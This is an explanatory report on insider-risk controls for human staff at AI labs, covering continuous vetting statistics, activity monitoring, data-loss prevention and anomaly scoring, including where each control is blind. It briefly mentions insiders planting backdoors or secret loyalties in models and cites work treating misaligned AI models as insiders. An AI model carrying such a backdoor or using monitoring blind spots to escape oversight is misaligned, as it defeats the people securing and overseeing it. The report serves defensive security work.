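# Continuous vetting and activity monitoring of staff at AI labs

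## What are continuous vetting and activity monitoring?

Continuous vetting and activity monitoring are two ways for an organisation to keep checking people it already trusts. Continuous vetting means automatically and repeatedly checking a person's records, such as arrests and debts, for as long as they hold a trusted position. Activity monitoring (in full, user activity monitoring) means recording what an identified person does on the organisation's devices and accounts. The US government applies both to staff who handle classified information. Interest in them has spread to AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because many scientists and engineers there have access to material that a competitor or foreign state would want.

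### Insiders and the harm they can do

An insider is a person who harms an organisation through access it has given them, whether on purpose, under pressure or by carelessness. The US government uses the word more broadly. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), applies it to anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, whether or not they do any harm. Including people who no longer have access matters for AI labs because researchers who resign keep what they know. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* adds that the harm may be malicious, complacent or unintentional. Some writers now extend the term to software. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies it to AI models whose behavior departs from what their developers intended, but staff vetting and monitoring cover only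 people.

The most obvious thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief who had the weights would need only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief could also run the model without the developer's safeguards (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

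Code and research results are valuable because a stolen training technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). The report cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An insider can also leak a lab's plans, such as its next research directions, sometimes in a single sentence.

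Some insiders may damage a model instead of stealing it. *AI Integrity* (2026) covers sabotage ranging from making a model less capable or reliable to planting a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off) or a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group). It rates the threat from insiders as moderately likely. Junior researchers and engineers have direct access to training pipelines, data and weights, and their work attracts less notice than an executive's. Executives, however, can often override the security controls. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions press accounts of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code, though few details are public. Staff may also misuse a powerful model that the company has not released, which *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026)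 lists as a danger alongside theft.

An employee may do any of these things for someone else. RAND describes bribery, persuasion, extortion, and placing trained candidates who apply for jobs like anyone else. Recruiters don't have to reveal whom they work for. They can tailor their story to the target, for example by telling an employee who thinks AI progress should slow down that a scheme will slow it. They can also ask for one small favour, such as copying a file, and then threaten to report it. An employee caught this way may have started with no debts, grievances or disloyal thoughts. RAND also attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who make mistakes without meaning any harm.

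How likely this is at an AI lab remains a matter of expert judgment, and none of the three expert consultations described here counted incidents. RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threats, and found general agreement that insiders are a significant source of risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 participants, whose top concern was human intelligence, meaning the recruitment or manipulation of people. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. Its agenda includes vetting adapted to staff with access to sensitive AI capabilities, but this is not among the ten priorities those experts scored as most important.

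### Six controls and one employee

Labs and governments use several controls against insiders, and people often run them together.

A hiring check is a background screening done once, before or at the start of employment. Continuous vetting continues after hiring. In US government work, it replaces periodic reinvestigation, the older practice of repeating a background investigation every five or ten years. *Continuous Vetting*, an explanation by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), describes automated checks against criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. A match produces an alert, a notice that someone should review the person or event. Staff first decide whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing, then gather facts, and then decide whether the person keeps their clearance.

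User activity monitoring collects data from the organisation's own machines. NITTF (2017), a bulletin from the US National Insider Threat Task Force, sets out what federal agencies must be able to collect: keystrokes, the full content of applications such as email and chat, screen captures, and the movements of files even after someone renames them, all tied to a named user. A private company may record much less.

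Two other kinds of software use such data. Data-loss prevention detects or blocks sensitive files leaving approved places, for instance by email or upload. Behavior analytics scores how much a person's activity differs from their own past activity or their colleagues'. The sixth control is reporting by colleagues, which some workplaces require. For example, DCSA (2026) reminds defense contractors and their cleared employees that they must report adverse information that could affect a colleague's eligibility for access to classified material. An insider-risk program is the team and procedures for combining vetting, monitoring and these reports, and for investigating alerts.

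A fictional employee's case shows how the controls differ. Martin Hale joins a lab's model-training team with a clean record. In his second year, a failed property purchase leaves him with heavy debts, and the police arrest him for drunk driving. At a conference he meets a man who introduces himself as an investor and pays him well for what the man calls advice. Hale starts to read design documents from a team he does not work with. He photographs a whiteboard with his own phone, tries to upload a folder of training code to a personal account, and tells the colleague at the next desk that the lab owes him. Four months later he resigns and joins a start-up that the investor funds. The table is for a lab that has all six controls, including record checks as extensive as the US government's.

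| Control | What it could see | What it could not see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring check | A clean record | Everything that came later |
| Continuous vetting | The arrest, and the debts once they reach a credit file | The investor's payments, if Hale hides them; anything Hale does at work |
| User activity monitoring | The documents he opened, the attempted upload, messages on work accounts | The photograph, the talk at the conference, his reasons |
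| Data-loss prevention | The attempted upload, which it might block | His reading, since no file left; the photograph |
| Behavior analytics | A jump in reading outside his own team | The same reading spread thinly over months; whether a new project explains it |
| Reports by colleagues | The complaint, perhaps the phone held up to the whiteboard | The upload, and debts he keeps to himself |

The arrest could surface quickly. In February, DCSA (2026) announced that it was extending an FBI service that reports changes to a person's criminal record in real time to more of the cleared industry workforce. But many people who will never steal anything have a drunk-driving arrest, a large debt or a habit of reading other teams' documents. Hale stands out only when someone considers the items together. Even then, nothing in the table would show what he remembers when he leaves.

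### Preventing, deterring, detecting and reconstructing

A control can serve four purposes, and success at one says little about the others.

Prevention makes the act impossible or at least harder. Data-loss prevention that blocks Hale's upload is one example. Another is a rule that staff may use the weights only through an interface built to resist copying, which RAND recommends for any lab that wants protection from insiders. A hiring check prevents harm only by stopping the lab from hiring someone.

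Deterrence depends on what people expect. The same set of RAND recommendations includes telling employees that the lab monitors their interactions with the weights. A system that rarely catches anyone may still deter staff if they believe it works. It will do little to deter an employee who thinks a favour they've been asked to do is harmless, or one whose family someone has threatened.

Detection means learning of an act, or of a growing risk, while there is still time to respond. Continuous vetting can detect the risk but not the act. DCSA presents it as a way to step in early, by helping the person resolve the problem or by suspending or revoking the clearance. An alert can reveal the act itself, but if an upload takes ten minutes and an analyst reads the alert the next morning, it is too late to prevent the theft. Some detection methods don't use alerts. For example, Brass-Gershovich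 and colleagues include mandatory vacations among the measures for labs that face state intelligence services, because a stand-in may notice something the usual employee has concealed.

Reconstruction means establishing who did what after the event. The directive that NITTF quotes gives user activity monitoring two aims, to detect insider threats and to support authorised investigations, and a system may be poor at the first but excellent at the second. For example, a complete log is useful for reconstruction even if nobody reads it until something goes wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list putting a unique marker in each user's copy of a sensitive file, which investigators can use to trace a leaked copy to its source, but only after the leak. After sabotage, the lab also needs such records to work out which changes to undo.

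Four terms help describe how well a system detects insiders. The hit rate is the share of insiders that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people or events that it flags. The base rate is the share of monitored people who are insiders. The predictive value is the share of flagged people who are insiders. When insiders are rare, the predictive value can be low even if the hit rate is high.

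### Why research staff are hard to monitor

Monitoring works best where honest work follows a regular pattern and theft looks different. For example, a bank teller who opens 400 accounts in an afternoon looks suspicious. Research staff are harder to monitor because much of their ordinary work would look suspicious if a teller did it.

Part of the difficulty is that a lab has to share many techniques with engineers, IT staff and others before anyone can apply them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the risk of a leak grows with every person who works with a technique. Researchers may also keep local copies of code and notebooks, and sensitive details collect in chat logs, shared documents, conference drafts, abandoned code repositories and checkpoints (snapshots of a model saved during training). Data-loss prevention depends on knowing which files are sensitive and where they belong,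 and neither is clear for this material.

Large transfers pose a related problem. RAND counted the size of a leading model's weights, which runs to terabytes, as an advantage for the defender because unauthorised copying on that scale is easier to notice. The advantage shrinks where staff move checkpoints and datasets of similar size as part of their jobs. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a few central servers and restricting how people use them, reasoning that most uses do not require free access to the full file. This is a sound approach for weights, but it does not work for research ideas, some of which amount to a few lines of pseudocode that a person can memorise.

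Irregular hours and workplaces also make activity logs harder to interpret. Training runs continue overnight, and a researcher who logs in at 3 a.m. to rescue one looks much the same in the log as a researcher who chose that hour to avoid being seen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that AI research goes on in homes, coworking spaces and conference venues, where physical security is weaker than in a controlled building. Other employers have the same problem. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new edition devotes more space to hybrid and remote work and to how each changes an organisation's control over access.

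Staff often move between competing AI labs, and occasionally someone steals from the lab they are leaving. Such theft can be hard to spot, because a researcher who is only changing jobs may also gather up old work, read more widely than usual and delete personal files. When people leave, a lab can close their accounts, collect their laptops and remind them of their confidentiality agreements, but it cannot take back their know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not even recognise which parts of their knowledge belong to the company.

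International backgrounds complicate vetting more than monitoring. Automated checks cover only the databases that the checking body can query, so a clean result for a researcher who grew up and studied abroad may mean that the relevant records are elsewhere. Foreign travel can trigger an alert in DCSA's process, but it is routine for someone whose parents live in another country. The strictest of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define deals with this by letting only people cleared under a single national system work with the most sensitive insights, which the lab would not routinely share with foreign-national staff. At a lab that recruits worldwide, this would exclude some researchers from its most important work.

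Open discussion may be the hardest feature to accommodate, because it is also how research gets done. Academic training rewards people for explaining their methods to strangers. Intelligence officers exploit this through elicitation, steering a seemingly collegial conversation towards the details they want. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say researchers are easy targets, partly because they may not know which technical details are secret and which they could publish. A conversation like this at a conference dinner does not appear in the lab's logs, and the researcher may not realise they gave anything away.

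## How does the US government vet cleared staff continuously, and what does it find?

The US government has enrolled more than four million people in continuous vetting under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of personnel vetting that began in 2018. Its quarterly figures on the program help show how soon such a system detects an arrest or a debt, but they are much less useful for judging whether it finds insider threats.

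### Why periodic reinvestigation ended

Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* cites a March 2017 document that put the interval between reinvestigations at six years for a Top Secret clearance and ten for Secret. Officials had lengthened both because investigators were behind. If the police arrested someone a year after a Secret reinvestigation and nobody reported it, an investigator might not look at the record for another nine years.

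In March 2018 the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee vetting, launched Trusted Workforce 2.0. Its first phase focused on the backlog of vetting cases, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). By April 2018 about 725,000 cases were waiting, according to *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The queue of initial investigations was down to about 100,000 by January 2026, DefenseScoop reported.

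The reform was therefore as much about reducing a backlog as about catching spies. GAO says the reform's aims include hiring people faster, letting them move between agencies, and gaining more insight into how the workforce behaves. Only the last of these directly concerns insider threats.

Periodic reinvestigation lasted until 2026. Jones explains that a presidential order still requires it, but officials decided in 2020 that enrolling someone in an adequate continuous vetting program satisfies the order. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 shows that agencies requested 73 reinvestigations that quarter, down from 7,716 in the first three months of 2025. DCSA, the defense agency that conducts about 95 percent of federal background investigations, stopped offering reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a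 few exceptions. DCSA (2026) had already told defense contractors in May that their staff no longer needed one, though those staff still fill in a long questionnaire every five years.

The change also means agencies may miss warning signs that appear in no database. A reinvestigation could include interviews with people who knew the employee, and an acquaintance might mention a generous new friend. Agencies can still order a reinvestigation, but only after something serious comes up.

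### One case, from enrolment to decision

Suppose Martin Hale, the fictional researcher with the debts and the drunk-driving arrest, had worked for a defense contractor and held a Secret clearance. His employer's security officer would give him an FBI notice about the arrest-reporting service. He would not have to sign the notice. DCSA would enrol him in Mirador, its computer system for continuous vetting. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances across the government, runs a second system that some agencies use instead.

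The system would then start the automated checks of criminal, terrorism, financial and public records, and of foreign travel. GAO's definition of continuous vetting also includes information that the employing agency holds and investigative steps triggered by a date or an event, such as a follow-up after an arrest.

The government would learn of Hale's arrest through Rap Back, short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back. The FBI keeps the fingerprints of everyone enrolled and compares them with other prints in its database. If the police fingerprint Hale, the match automatically triggers a notice in real time. The service depends on fingerprints reaching the FBI, so it would probably miss an arrest in another country or a police encounter in which no prints were taken.

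The start of Hale's coverage would depend on when he last gave his fingerprints. DCSA planned to begin on 1 April 2026 with contractor staff whose prints it received in May 2018 or later, followed by people whose prints went on file with the FBI in June 2010 or later. People with no prints on file come last, on a date DCSA has not set, and their employers may have to pay for the fingerprinting.

The reviewer who validates the resulting alert would check whether the record belongs to this Martin Hale and whether anyone has already reported the matter. Cleared staff must still report such things themselves, and Jones points out that an alert looks different when the employee disclosed the problem first. In the official statistics, an alert is "actionable" if the information was new, and alerts that the employee or a third party had already reported are counted separately.

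If the alert raises a question that can't be answered from the record, the case goes to DCSA's investigators. ClearanceJobs reported on a September 2026 meeting where contractors and officials discussed this process. DCSA has trouble reaching some people because they have changed employers or left trusted positions. One participant complained that investigators sometimes contact an employee directly and only later involve the company's security officer, who usually has the employee's current details. Hale might well keep working on his existing contract throughout, but an open alert could stop him from moving to a new one.

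Finally, an adjudicator decides whether he keeps his clearance. With a single arrest and a repayment plan, he might well keep it. More serious concerns don't always lead to removal either, and an alert gives no protection until someone acts on it. Newhouse (2026), in *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*, reported an inspector general's findings about staff at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Department officials rejected the suggestion that these employees had gone years without appropriate vetting.

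Contractors at the September meeting asked how long this process takes, but DCSA had no figure. The nearest comparison is the decision on a contractor's first Top Secret clearance, which takes an average of 126 days after the investigation is complete.

### Who is enrolled, and in what

The government is introducing continuous vetting in three stages, numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. Stage 1.5 checks more data sources than stage 1.25, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for January to March 2026. Everyone in a national security position, including all holders of clearances, is at 1.5. They should move to 2.0 in fiscal 2028, if the new computer system is ready. (The US fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.)

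Enrolment is further behind for staff in "public trust" positions, who could damage confidence in the government by abusing their jobs but don't affect national security. The Council wanted all of them enrolled by September 2025, but 54 percent were enrolled by June 2026. Enrolment of low-risk staff should start in 2027, and the target for enrolling the whole workforce is September 2028.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
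| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolled share of the whole vetted workforce | 70% (January to March 2025) | 78% (April to June 2026) |
| Enrolled share of public-trust staff | 6% (January to March 2025) | 54% (April to June 2026) |
| New actionable alerts per quarter, as Jones measured them from a chart | about 125,000 (July to September 2025) | about 53,000 (January to March 2026) |
| Alert cases awaiting investigation | 9,000 (start of April to June 2026) | 27,000 (end of the same quarter) |

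Enrolment overstates coverage. DCSA's director confirmed to GAO that the agency was not yet continuously vetting everyone it had enrolled. According to The Cipher Brief, he had earlier told a congressional hearing that the extent of the checks depended on how long people had held a clearance and what job they did. The Council downgraded its risk-management goal from "fair" to "poor" in early 2026 because adoption had been too slow. It kept the "poor" rating the next quarter, citing delays in enhancing the vetting.

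### The queue behind the alerts

Alert cases tripled from 9,000 to 27,000, which is the most worrying change in the table because it means the government is finding problems faster than it can investigate them. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for April to June 2026 includes these cases in a total queue of more than 152,000 investigations, up from 98,000 in January. The Council's main report for the same quarter gives the total as 121,000. The difference of 31,000 is close to the number of alert cases, so the main report may leave them out, but neither document explains the difference.

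The two public explanations for the growth also differ. The metrics file lists alerts as the first cause and a surge in requests for new investigations as the second, while DCSA officials at the September meeting attributed the growth largely to new investigations. The officials' explanation seems more accurate, since on the larger count alert cases account for about 18,000 of the quarter's rise of roughly 50,000.

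Nobody has explained publicly why the alert cases tripled. In the same quarter, DCSA was due to begin enrolling contractors in Rap Back, and the enrolled share of public-trust staff rose from 35 to 54 percent. Either could have contributed. Contractors asked in September whether DCSA could tell which issues came from Rap Back. That information would show whether Rap Back contributed to the increase.

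The National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system for vetting across most of the government, was supposed to help with this load. The Defense Department has been building it since 2016, after intruders compromised records at the government's personnel office, including vetting files on more than 22 million people. (An AI lab that gathered arrests, debts and family ties into one database would create a similar target.) According to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony by a GAO director, the department expected to finish in 2019, missed that date and later ones, and paused development in 2024 to rethink its approach. By then it had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems together, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion on NBIS through fiscal 2031.

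Continuous vetting still runs on the older systems. A third of the agencies in a GAO survey reported that NBIS delays had disrupted their continuous vetting. The department now aims to complete development by the end of fiscal 2027, but Czyz found the schedule unreliable. Managers had not worked out which tasks would delay the rest if they slipped, or analysed the risks to the overall schedule. They replied that such a plan would misrepresent their more flexible way of working. Since April 2025 the Council has postponed at least 46 percent of the milestones that depend on NBIS, and the reform will now finish in 2028 instead of 2026.

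### How many alerts would 3,000 staff produce?

Continuous vetting produces an average of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people per quarter, according to trade reporting on the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the second half of 2025. The report does not give the period over which the figure was averaged.

It fits the other evidence for at least one quarter. Jones estimated about 50,000 new actionable alerts for October to December 2025 by measuring the bars of an official chart that has no numbers on it. With between four and five million people enrolled, that is 1.0 to 1.25 alerts per 100 people. For the previous quarter, Jones's estimate of about 125,000 alerts works out at 2.5 or more per 100, and the Council has not explained the drop.

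For an employer with 3,000 staff, the average rate gives 34 alerts a quarter, or about 136 a year. At the mid-2025 rate, it would be 300 or more. These figures count alerts rather than people, and one person can generate several in a bad year. They also exclude anything staff had already reported, which someone still has to read and file.

Even if an AI lab could get the same records, its total could be higher or lower. Well-paid researchers may have fewer unpaid debts than the federal workforce, but those with family abroad may set off more travel alerts. A small team could handle the 136 alerts, which would come to between two and three a week. There may be so few insiders who mean harm that none of the alerts would concern one.

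Alert counts from different agencies are not comparable. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that DHS handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. That is several times the number DCSA's chart shows for people across the government in any quarter, so DHS must be counting something broader, perhaps every raw match. DHS rated 92 percent of its alerts low-risk, 6 percent medium-risk and 2 percent, or about 10,000, high-risk.

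There is little public information about what the alerts contain. The Council's metrics file charts the percentage of alerts that were previously unknown, but the bars are unlabelled. In September 2026, contractors were still pressing DCSA to say what types of alert the system generates. Without that breakdown, outsiders cannot tell whether the typical new alert is about an unpaid credit card bill, a drunk-driving arrest or a counterintelligence concern.

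### Earlier warnings, but no count of spies

The best-supported claim for continuous vetting is that it finds problems sooner. According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA estimates that continuous vetting alerts it to troubling behavior three years earlier for people in high-risk positions and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk positions.

A problem that arises at a random point in a six-year cycle comes, on average, three years before the next reinvestigation, which matches DCSA's figure for high-risk positions. In a ten-year cycle the average gap is five years, but DCSA's figure is seven. Late reinvestigations could explain the difference, as could problems that tend to arise early in the cycle, but the Council doesn't show how DCSA got its number. Even without a precise estimate, a notice on the day of an arrest is clearly better than a file review years later.

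In GAO's survey, at least 31 of 45 agencies credited continuous vetting or related record checks with reducing risk, saving money or some other benefit. Fewer, 23 of the 45, agreed that the wider reform had improved their ability to manage risk while bringing in new staff. Contractors were less positive, with an estimated 22 percent seeing an improvement and 45 percent seeing no change. A security office may value early news of arrests even if it has never encountered a spy, so these opinions about administration don't show how well vetting detects spies.

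The published statistics don't show whether the program has caught spies. The quarterly reports give figures for enrolments, alerts and days. They don't separate alerts that exposed espionage from those that exposed a missed loan payment, or record how many alerts led to a suspended or revoked clearance. A spy case could appear in a court file or a classified report without being identifiable in these figures.

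Supporters can fairly object that a count of captured spies would miss the program's main benefit, which is prevention. If DCSA learns of Hale's debts in month two and someone helps him arrange repayments, the investor's offer in month six may not tempt him. Prevention of this kind is plausible but hard to measure, because it leaves no case to count. It also works only on people whose troubles create records. Supervisors had warned Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman who leaked classified documents online, for looking at intelligence outside his job, but those warnings would not appear in a credit file or arrest database.

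ODNI requires agencies to submit data on many parts of the clearance process, including continuous vetting alerts, but its officials told GAO that they use the data to assess progress only on speed. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) also found that the stated goal of vetting, to "establish and maintain a trusted workforce", is too broad to measure results against. An agency can therefore know that it took 13 days to review an alert but not whether the review improved security.

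Even the existing statistics are unreliable. GAO checked 305 of them from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 39 percent inaccurate and 24 percent incomplete. More than half of the inaccurate ones were off by at least 50 percent. The sample was not random, but the seven agencies report on more than 90 percent of people with clearances. Among the statistics on speed, which ODNI watches most closely, 86 percent were inaccurate, mostly because DCSA had used the wrong method to leave out the slowest cases. That error made the process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. GAO could check the statistics only against the agencies' own case files, so it would not have caught errors in those files.

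Outside scrutiny has weakened in one respect. Biometric Update reported that in December 2023 Congress repealed a requirement for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to assess whether their agencies' enhanced vetting programs were effective and fair. GAO, however, was still urging ODNI in July 2026 to act on its recommendations about clearance oversight, according to *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026).

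The government has the records for two studies that would do much to answer this question. The first would follow a sample of alerts and count how many were dismissed by officials, how many led to help or a warning, and how many led to someone losing a clearance. The second would take people convicted of espionage or leaking and run the present checks on their records from before the first offence. If most of those records turned out clean, earlier alerts would not have helped in most cases.

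## What does activity monitoring record, and how does it raise an alert?

Activity monitoring creates records from an employee's devices and work accounts, and software searches them for events that someone should review. Continuous vetting instead relies on records that police forces, courts and lenders already keep. The US government's rules for classified systems specify what activity monitoring should collect.

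### The government's requirements

In October 2011, the year after WikiLeaks began publishing classified documents that Chelsea Manning had copied, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required agencies with classified networks to set up programs for detecting insider threats. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains the order and the minimum standards that followed it. It requires agencies to be able to monitor what users do on every classified network and to let only authorised staff see the results. Cleared employees must also sign a statement accepting that the agency may monitor them on its unclassified networks.

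The Committee on National Security Systems sets security rules for government computers that handle classified, military and intelligence work, and its Directive 504 contains the technical detail on user activity monitoring. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* gives the minimum as keystrokes, application content (including any data the user imports or exports), screen captures and file tracking, all tied to a named user.

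An agency can limit when and on whom it uses these capabilities. DTEX's *Proactive Insider Risk Management for the Public Sector* (2024), a brochure from a company that sells monitoring software, describes software that collects metadata about every user, such as which programs ran and which files moved. It records screens and keystrokes only for people the agency has singled out for closer observation. DTEX puts the metadata at 5 megabytes per user per day and says the directive requires agencies to keep monitoring data for at least five years. For an employer with 3,000 staff, that comes to about 27 terabytes over five years, which is cheap to store but far more expensive to have people review.

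The directive is weaker on analysis. It says agencies "should" feed the data into a system that can identify anomalous behavior, so an agency could comply by building a large archive that nobody searches until after a leak. Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat* (2025), a commentary by a DTEX executive, argues for making anomaly detection compulsory. It cites Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division. The authorities arrested him in May 2025 for allegedly trying to pass handwritten notes from Top Secret material to someone he thought was a foreign agent. He had made no large file transfers, but the commentary says changes in his file access and evident dissatisfaction might have prompted someone to step in earlier. That is possible, though DTEX sells anomaly detection software, and such signs are much easier to spot after an arrest.

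Most of these rules cover only classified systems. DoD (2024), the Defense Department's instruction on insider threats, requires Directive 504 monitoring on classified systems, including those that contractors run. For unclassified systems, each part of the department decides on monitoring according to its own priorities and risks. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program (InTP) Maturity Framework* (2018) encourages agencies to go further and monitor every government device that cleared staff can access. The rules don't bind an AI lab that does no classified work, but the lab can use them and the framework as a checklist.

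The checklist may soon change. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) gave the Committee 90 days to review all its directives and another 90 to withdraw or harmonise those it selected.

### Data-loss prevention, step by step

Directive 504 is about recording people, whereas data-loss prevention focuses on files and tries to stop sensitive ones from leaving the organisation. The National Security Agency's guidance *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Data Pillar* (2024) describes how an organisation builds up data-loss prevention.

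The organisation first inventories its data and labels each file by sensitivity. Owners do this by hand at first, and software takes over as the volume grows. At an AI lab, labels might distinguish between published code, training code and model weights. A training run can save a new checkpoint every few hours, so the job that saves each one has to label it.

Labels go missing, so the software also has to recognise content. It can look for key terms, such as a project's code name, or for patterns, such as the typical format of a password or access key. It can match whole files against a list of known ones. It can also compute short codes from a document, called fingerprints, that can identify a passage even after someone has edited the rest. These methods all work better on files than on ideas, because a researcher who describes an unpublished training method in new words may leave the software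 nothing to match.

Next, the organisation chooses where to check. NSA calls these places enforcement points and warns that tools at the network's outer boundary are not enough. Software on a laptop can check files copied to removable storage, a network gateway can check uploads, and controls in cloud accounts can check which files are shared. Microsoft, for example, sells tools that label whole team sites and monitor what people do with sensitive files on their devices.

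When a file matches a rule, the software can record the event, warn the user or block the action. NSA recommends starting in a monitor-only mode, studying the results, adjusting the rules and only then switching to blocking. Without this testing, a badly written rule against large uploads could stop a lab's training run from saving its work. When Martin Hale, the fictional researcher, tries to upload a folder of training code to a personal account, a warning might be more useful than a silent log entry. Someone who had picked the wrong account by mistake would stop. If Hale confirmed the upload anyway, investigators would have better evidence that he meant to do it.

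### How behavior analytics scores a person

Data-loss prevention would not flag Hale for reading another team's design documents, because no file leaves the lab, but behavior analytics might. It turns the logs into numbers called features, such as documents opened per week, and compares each one with two baselines: the person's own past activity and the recent activity of similar colleagues.

The table shows the calculation for one of Hale's weeks, using invented numbers. The "spread" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number usually varies. Each deviation is this week's number minus the average, divided by the spread.

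| Feature | Hale's average (spread) | Colleagues' average (spread) | This week | Deviation from own past | Deviation from colleagues | Mean deviation | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents opened outside own team | 4 (2) | 6 (4) | 16 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 0.5 |
| Logins after midnight | 1 (1) | 2 (1) | 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gigabytes copied to laptop | 10 (5) | 15 (5) | 15 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

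Hale's score is the weighted sum of the mean deviations: 0.5 × 4.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 2.4. If the lab has set its threshold at 2, this score triggers an alert. A colleague with the same baselines who had just joined a new project and read the same 16 documents to catch up would also score 2.4.

*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) uses a weighted sum of this kind and sets the weights from records of past breaches. Few labs will have enough known breaches to do that, so they will mostly set the weights by judgment.

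*Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) points out that the period of comparison also matters. Over a month in which the other three weeks were ordinary, Hale would open 28 outside documents instead of his usual 16. If his weeks vary independently, the monthly spread is 4, and his deviation from his own past falls from 6 to 3.

Some designs use more than one threshold. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) uses one for an early warning and another for a confirmed alert, and adjusts the warning threshold according to each user's "trust score". Earlier alerts, true or false, affect how easily a person triggers the next one. This seems risky, because an innocent employee whose trust score fell after a false alarm would be more likely to face another.

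*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* describes a 2026 detector that uses a language model to score written summaries of simulated employees' days. The developers train the model on summaries of innocent days, then measure how badly it predicts the text of a new one. The score is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A piece with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6. A high score means only that the model predicted the summary poorly. The summaries also include job details and simulated personality traits, so an unusual person could score higher on an ordinary day.

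Google's Facade system deals with the new-project problem by taking account of whom people work with. Google has used it since 2018 (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024). Whenever someone opens a document, database table or internal web page, Facade describes the item by the people who opened it before. It describes the user by job type, length of employment and closest colleagues, which it works out from shared meetings, code reviews, managers and budgets. A neural network converts each description into a list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists is the anomaly score.

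Facade learns without examples of theft. Its training data pairs real events with false ones, made by matching one employee's description with an item that somebody else opened, and the network learns to tell them apart. Under simplifying assumptions, Kantchelian and colleagues prove that this ranks events by a ratio called lift:

P(*a*, *c*) / (P(*a*) × P(*c*))

Here *a* is the access and *c* is the user's working context. The lower the lift, the more suspicious the access. Suppose a design document accounts for one in 100,000 of all accesses at a company. If it accounts for one in 1,000 accesses by people with Hale's job and colleagues, the lift is 100 and Facade gives his access a low anomaly score, even though the document is rarely opened across the company. If it accounts for one in a million of their accesses, the lift is 0.1 and the score is high.

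Facade then removes some likely false alarms. If several people with similar colleagues open similar items at about the same time, they probably share a work reason, so Facade drops those events. It also groups a person's activity over seven days into clusters of similar events and adds up the highest score from each cluster, so a web page load that generates fifty log entries isn't counted fifty times.

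An analyst still has to find out why the person did it. For Hale, that means checking whether he has a new assignment, what his manager knows and whether other reports support the same concern. DoD's instruction assigns this work to a "hub", a team that combines monitoring data with personnel, security and counterintelligence information. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) recommends privacy training for these reviewers because the data can damage careers or be highly embarrassing.

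### Narrow rules at an AI lab

Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade cannot detect malicious access that looks like the person's everyday work, and that Google relies on other defenses to catch it. This is a serious limitation for AI labs, because the engineers best placed to steal the weights may be the ones who handle them every day.

A narrow rule avoids the problem because it describes a forbidden event, whoever causes it. The table gives one possible rule for each of a lab's main systems.

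| System | What its logs can record | A narrow rule | An innocent event that could trigger it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight storage | Who read a file, how much data moved and where it went | Weights go to a destination that is not on the approved list | A new data centre opens before anyone updates the list |
| Code repository | Who copied, changed or approved code | Training code changes without a second person's approval | An urgent repair at night |
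| Training cluster | Who started a job, and which data, code and weights it used | A job loads restricted weights without an approved project number | Someone mistypes the number |
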